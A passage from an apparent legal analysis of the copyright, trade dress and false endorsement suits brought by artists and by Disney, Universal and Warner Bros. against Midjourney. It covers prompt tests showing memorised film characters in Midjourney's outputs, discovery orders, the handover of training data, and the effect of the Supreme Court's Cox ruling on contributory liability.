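The artists cited *Chihuly v. Kaindl*, which gives them some support. The court in that case allowed a trade dress claim over several series of glass sculptures with a shared look. But that was also a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it shows that such a claim can survive that stage, as the five artists' claim already has.

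Neither the false endorsement claim nor the trade dress claim depends on whether training is fair use. In a June 2025 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Cisneros wrote that the question for both is whether Midjourney's use of the names and styles was likely to cause confusion about the artists' affiliation with it. She said the contents of the training data are irrelevant to false endorsement, and she did not see how they would help with trade dress, which involves comparing the artists' works with Midjourney's outputs. The artists could therefore lose on copyright and still win on these claims. For trade dress, they are asking for three times their actual losses, plus legal fees.

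At summary judgment, example images and a list of names may not be enough to show that buyers associate a style with one artist. Courts look at evidence such as consumer surveys, sales, advertising and how long the artist has used the style exclusively. Andersen has an easier task than Rutkowski because her work has a recurring character that readers can recognise, while the description of his style could cover a whole tradition of fantasy painting.

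## The Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. suits over film and television characters

Early in their case, the artists admitted that Midjourney's images rarely match any particular picture in the training data. Disney and Universal, by contrast, built their complaint on images that plainly show characters they own. Many of its pages put a Midjourney image beside a studio's own picture of Yoda, Homer Simpson, Elsa or Shrek.

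Suing over characters gives the studios an advantage because copyright can protect a distinctive character but not a style. Midjourney could therefore infringe by showing Yoda in a pose that appears in no film. The studios also object to Midjourney copying their films for training, but they could lose that claim on fair use grounds and still win their claim over the outputs.

### From a prompt to a claim

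In one example from Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), Midjourney returned a picture of Yoda for the prompt "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX". The studios printed the picture next to Disney's character. They say Midjourney reproduced the character by making the picture, publicly displayed it by showing it to the subscriber, and distributed it by offering it for download.

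The studios also treat the picture of Yoda as evidence about training. They argue that Midjourney could produce it only because it had copied Disney's work and its model still held data about that work. The copying is hard to dispute, since a model that had never trained on pictures of Yoda would be unlikely to draw him from his name. But Yoda also appears on posters and toys and in fan art, so the picture doesn't prove that Midjourney copied the films themselves.

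Some prompts named no character. "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man, and the single word "Pixar" produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* The studios also searched Explore, a public gallery on Midjourney's website, for dozens of their characters and found images that other subscribers had made, often with the prompts attached.

The studios' main claim is that Midjourney itself infringes their copyrights. They also argue that if a court decides subscribers make the copies, Midjourney is liable for their infringement.

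### Warnings, filters and money

In late 2024, Disney sent Midjourney a letter that named characters including Spider-Man, Groot and Buzz Lightyear. According to the studios, Midjourney told Disney's lawyers on 11 December that it was reviewing the letter, then stopped responding. In its answer to the complaint, Midjourney (2025) said it received the letter on 11 December and admitted it had not responded before the lawsuit. Disney therefore gave Midjourney about six months to act. Universal seems to have given it very little time, since Universal's letter, according to Midjourney's answer, arrived just before the studios sued.

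The studios wanted Midjourney to reject prompts that ask for their characters, or to screen the images before showing them. Midjourney already blocked some prompts for violence or nudity, and the studios say that rival services had similar controls for copyright. Midjourney admitted that it had no measures specific to the studios' works, but denied that it needed any. Midjourney could easily filter the word "Yoda", but a prompt such as "superhero fight scene" is harder because the company would have to recognise Spider-Man in the finished image.

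Midjourney subscriptions cost $10 to $120 a month. The studios put the company's revenue at more than $200 million in 2023 and $300 million in 2024. Midjourney confirmed the 2023 figure and denied the 2024 one, without giving another.

Disney and Universal want damages and Midjourney's profits or, if they prefer, statutory damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work. That maximum requires wilful infringement, which Disney's unanswered letter could help show. Each work brings only one award, even if Midjourney's users made a million pictures based on it. For 100 works, the most the studios could get in statutory damages is $15 million, which Midjourney could probably afford.

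An injunction could affect the company more. The studios want the court to bar Midjourney from copying, displaying or distributing their works, and from offering its image or video service without copyright protection measures. Their lead lawyer, David Singer, has said that they want only to stop Midjourney copying their films and shows, not to shut it down or stop AI technology (Sizov, 2026, *Midjourney*, on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA). An order requiring filters would fit that aim, but one that treated the trained models as unlawful copies would be much more disruptive, because Midjourney might have to retrain them.

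### The tests by Marcus and Southen

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, and the film artist Reid Southen had reported similar results in January 2024, in an *IEEE Spectrum* article on what they called a visual plagiarism problem. They gave version 6 of Midjourney short prompts and looked for recognisable film and television images in the output. Some of the results closely matched stills from *Avengers: Infinity War*. Disney and Universal reproduced these and several results from prompts that named no character:

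| Prompt | Characters in the output |
|---|---|
| "screencap" | Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa |
| "popular movie screencap" | Iron Man |
| "animated toys" | *Toy Story* characters |
| "man in robes with light sword, movie screen cap" | Luke Skywalker |
| "protocol droid from classic sci-fi movie" | R2-D2 and C-3PO |
| "popular 90's animated cartoon with yellow skin" | The Simpsons |
| "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" | Minions |

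Some of these prompts point to a particular character. "Protocol droid" is a *Star Wars* term, and a person asked to draw a yellow cartoon character in goggles and overalls might well draw a Minion too. "Screencap" and "animated toys" are better evidence because they don't specify a character, which makes it harder for Midjourney to attribute the result entirely to the user.

The *Infinity War* images are the best evidence of memorisation. A model could learn what Iron Man looks like from thousands of different pictures, but a near copy of one shot suggests that the model trained on that shot, perhaps many times.

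The examples show that Midjourney could produce such images, but not how often it did. Marcus and Southen were looking for them, and the studios showed the images that resembled their characters without saying how many attempts they had made. Including the word "screencap" in a prompt also makes film stills more likely. Ordinary users may have got such results much less often, and later versions of Midjourney may behave differently.

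### The Warner Bros. suit

Warner Bros. Discovery sued Midjourney in September 2025, using the same law firm as Disney and Universal. The suit added characters such as Superman, Batman and Scooby-Doo. According to *Scooby-Doo and the Case of Stolen IP*, an article on the site of Loyola Law School's entertainment law review, Warner Bros. attached dozens of comparisons between outputs and stills from its films. Warner Bros. also said that the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle" produced its characters without naming them, and cited material users had shared on Discord.

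The Warner Bros. suit mainly added a third studio's catalogue to the dispute rather than changing the legal theory, and it increased the number of works for which Midjourney might have to pay.

### Holz's response and Midjourney's answer

On the day Disney and Universal filed the first suit, someone asked Holz during his weekly call with users whether it would endanger the company. He said he couldn't discuss legal matters "because the world isn't cool like that", as Chen and O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. He added, "I think Midjourney is going to be around for a very long time." He did not respond to the accusations.

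Midjourney answered the Disney and Universal complaint on 6 August 2025. Its lawyers wrote that training on billions of public images resembles the way people learn to draw, by absorbing patterns through practice rather than memorising particular works. They said the model responds to a user's prompt by making a new image rather than retrieving a stored one.

The studios reply that a model contains a copy of a work if Midjourney can use the model to produce the work again, even if the work isn't stored as an ordinary image file. Midjourney's description of the process is broadly accurate, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because a newly made picture can still infringe copyright, for example when an artist draws Spider-Man from memory.

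On fair use, Midjourney cited *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, in which the judges called training on books highly transformative. Those rulings help its defence of training much more than its defence of the outputs, because neither judge was dealing with a model that gave users recognisable copies of the plaintiffs' works. Midjourney also said that only a small fraction of its training images may contain frames from the studios' productions. Even if that is true, the fair use factor on the amount used doesn't depend on how much else the defendant copied, as Judge Cisneros had pointed out in the artists' case.

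Midjourney described its service as a tool for users' expression. It said that people create images through experimentation and repeated instructions, and that its terms forbid infringement. It also said it cannot know whether an image infringes without a notice from the copyright owner and information about how the image is used. Users might want a picture of Darth Vader for fan art, satire or a private experiment.

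The studios answer that Midjourney chose what to train on, runs the software, and supplies costumes, backgrounds and other details that nobody requested. Their shortest prompts support this best, because a user who types "Yoda" chooses the character but Midjourney's system determines almost everything else in the picture. Some uses of a character may be fair, as Midjourney argues, but that doesn't explain why it should be free to display the results in its own gallery, whatever each user intended.

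Midjourney also said the studios should have used its takedown procedure under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by sending the web addresses of particular images. The studios reply that they warned the company and it ignored them. A takedown notice could remove a picture of Yoda from Explore, but it wouldn't stop subscribers from generating more.

Midjourney said that the studios had identified no harm. The studios had already argued in their complaint that Midjourney undercuts companies that pay to use their characters. This argument is stronger than the artists' argument about lost commissions, because studios already license characters for toys, games and clothing. The studios will still need evidence that Midjourney's images replace some of those licences.

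Finally, Midjourney accused the studios of hypocrisy. It said that many dozens of its subscribers had signed up with the studios' corporate email addresses, and that the studios' visual effects suppliers also used Midjourney. It quoted Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, as calling technology "an invaluable tool for artists". Disney's chief legal officer, Horacio Gutierrez, had already said that the company was optimistic about AI but that "piracy is piracy", according to MLex's *Hollywood studios join copyright battles against GenAI by suing Midjourney* (2025). Using an image generator is consistent with objecting to how its maker obtained the training data. The accusation would be more damaging if the studios had trained their own models on other people's work without permission.

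### The studios' own use of AI

Midjourney asked the court to make the studios hand over documents on their development and use of image and video generators. It also asked for every prompt that the studios or their agents had tried while preparing the complaints, along with the results.

Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin granted only part of the request on 15 June 2026. He rejected Midjourney's argument that the documents would show its technology was transformative. Midjourney also argued that the documents could show that training on unlicensed material was customary in the industry. Richlin accepted that custom might have some relevance, but noted that courts consistently reject "everybody else is doing it" as a defence to infringement. He ordered the studios to produce documents on AI tools meant to make images or videos of the disputed characters for consumers, including the tools' training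 data, but allowed them to withhold documents on tools for internal use.

Midjourney also wanted the documents to support a defence called unclean hands, which can prevent a plaintiff from winning because of its own misconduct. Richlin wrote that the misconduct must relate directly to the claim and must have injured the defendant. A studio's private use of AI would not meet that test.

Richlin also let the studios withhold the prompts they had tried but not used in their complaints, because these would reveal their lawyers' thinking. Midjourney said this would let the studios pass off carefully engineered images as typical ones. Richlin thought the missing prompts would make little difference to damages, because subscribers had entered tens of millions of prompts associated with the studios' works. The parties were working out how to sample those prompts.

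The number is striking, although a prompt associated with a work does not always produce an infringing image. Given this number, the case seems likely to eventually depend more on what subscribers did than on examples chosen by lawyers.

Tushnet objected in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that the ruling makes it harder to find out how hard it was to get an infringing image. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney’s motion to compel discovery* pointed out that a magistrate judge in *Concord Music v. Anthropic* had found statistics on this relevant. Ten failed attempts for every infringing image would suggest that Midjourney produces such images less readily than ten successes in a row would. But Richlin said that Midjourney could investigate the studios' prompts itself, and it may be able to find many of them in its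 own records.

Midjourney objected to the ruling on 29 June and asked Judge Kronstadt to remove the limits. It argued that the studios could pick documents that supported their claims of market harm and withhold those that would help its defence. According to Sizov, Midjourney also said that if a studio had trained a model on unlicensed work to make storyboards, this would show the industry's custom just as well as a consumer product would. Singer called the search for documents a "fishing expedition", according to *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026).

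The storyboard argument is reasonable on the question of custom, since the training would be the same whether or not the public saw the results. But Midjourney faces a demanding standard, because a district judge normally changes a magistrate judge's discovery ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. Both sides had finished their written arguments by 23 July, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

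### Handing over the training data

The studios have obtained far more from Midjourney than the artists, who have access only to its LAION data. On 29 September 2026, Judge Richlin approved an agreement between the studios and Midjourney covering the video model and versions 4 to 8 of the image model.

According to PayAuthors, the order requires Midjourney to identify every place where it stores the training images and videos, then copy all of them to cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control and Midjourney cannot access. The copy must include captions, other metadata, and any numerical representations of the files that Midjourney kept. A named person must swear that the company has left nothing out, and the studios can question that person under oath. The two sides will share the costs.

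Access to the training data should replace much of the guesswork about how Midjourney trained its models. The studios' complaint relied on Holz's 2022 comment to The Verge that everyone "grabs everything they can" and that they "dump it in a huge file". The word "they" suggests that he was describing the industry as a whole. The studios' experts can now search for frames from particular films, check how the captions describe them, and count duplicates, which make memorisation more likely. If they find a still that also appears almost unchanged in an output, the studios will have evidence of copying in both the training data and the output. The data won't settle whether the copying was fair use.

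### *Cox* and the contributory claim

In March 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating songs. The Court ruled that knowledge alone does not make a company liable for contributory infringement. According to the summary in *AdTech Law Digest*, the company must have induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

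In July, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory infringement claim, a strategy that had already worked for OpenAI, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*. Midjourney argued that the studios had not alleged that it actively encouraged infringement, MLex reported. The studios responded in August that Midjourney was misreading *Cox*, which still allows claims over intentionally promoting infringement.

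*Cox* weakens parts of the complaint. The studios had argued that Midjourney was liable because it knew about the infringement from their letters and failed to add filters. After *Cox*, knowing about infringement and failing to act is not enough for liability. The claim that Midjourney tailored its service to infringement also looks weak, because people use it to make many pictures that have nothing to do with Disney.

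The studios' better argument is that Midjourney uses Explore to attract subscribers by showing them pictures of famous characters and the prompts that produced them. Midjourney replies that its users created the pictures. The studios' argument is much stronger if Midjourney selected the pictures to advertise what the service can do, as they allege, than if a search engine simply returned them.

Each side can cite an older Supreme Court precedent. In 1984, as the Brooklyn Law School article *When AI Draws Batman* recounts, the Court ruled against Disney and Universal when they tried to hold Sony liable for copying by owners of its Betamax video recorder. In 2005, it ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster, which had promoted its software for piracy. Ambartsumian, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, thought filters would move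 Midjourney closer to Sony and further from Grokster. The comparison with Sony is limited, though, because Midjourney generates every image on its own system, while Sony sold a machine and had no part in what buyers recorded.

*Cox* does not protect every AI company from a contributory claim. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a case in which Nvidia argued that its toolkit for building language models was as general-purpose as an internet connection. The court focused on one feature instead of the whole toolkit, and let the claim continue because the toolkit allegedly included scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. The studios could ask Judge Kronstadt to focus on the Explore gallery in the same way, although a gallery is a less direct tool for copying than a download script.

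The motion was still pending in mid-October. If Midjourney wins it, the vicarious claim and the direct infringement claims over training and outputs will remain. Midjourney has admitted that it has the right and ability to moderate prompts, which helps the studios show control. They must also show that it profits directly from the infringement. That may be harder, because a subscriber on a given plan pays the same monthly fee whether or not they generate pictures of Yoda, and Midjourney denies that people subscribe for the studios' characters.

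The contributory claim matters most if the court decides that users, not Midjourney, make the images. The studios would then have only that claim and the vicarious claim over what users generate. If the court decides that Midjourney makes the images, the studios won't need either claim.
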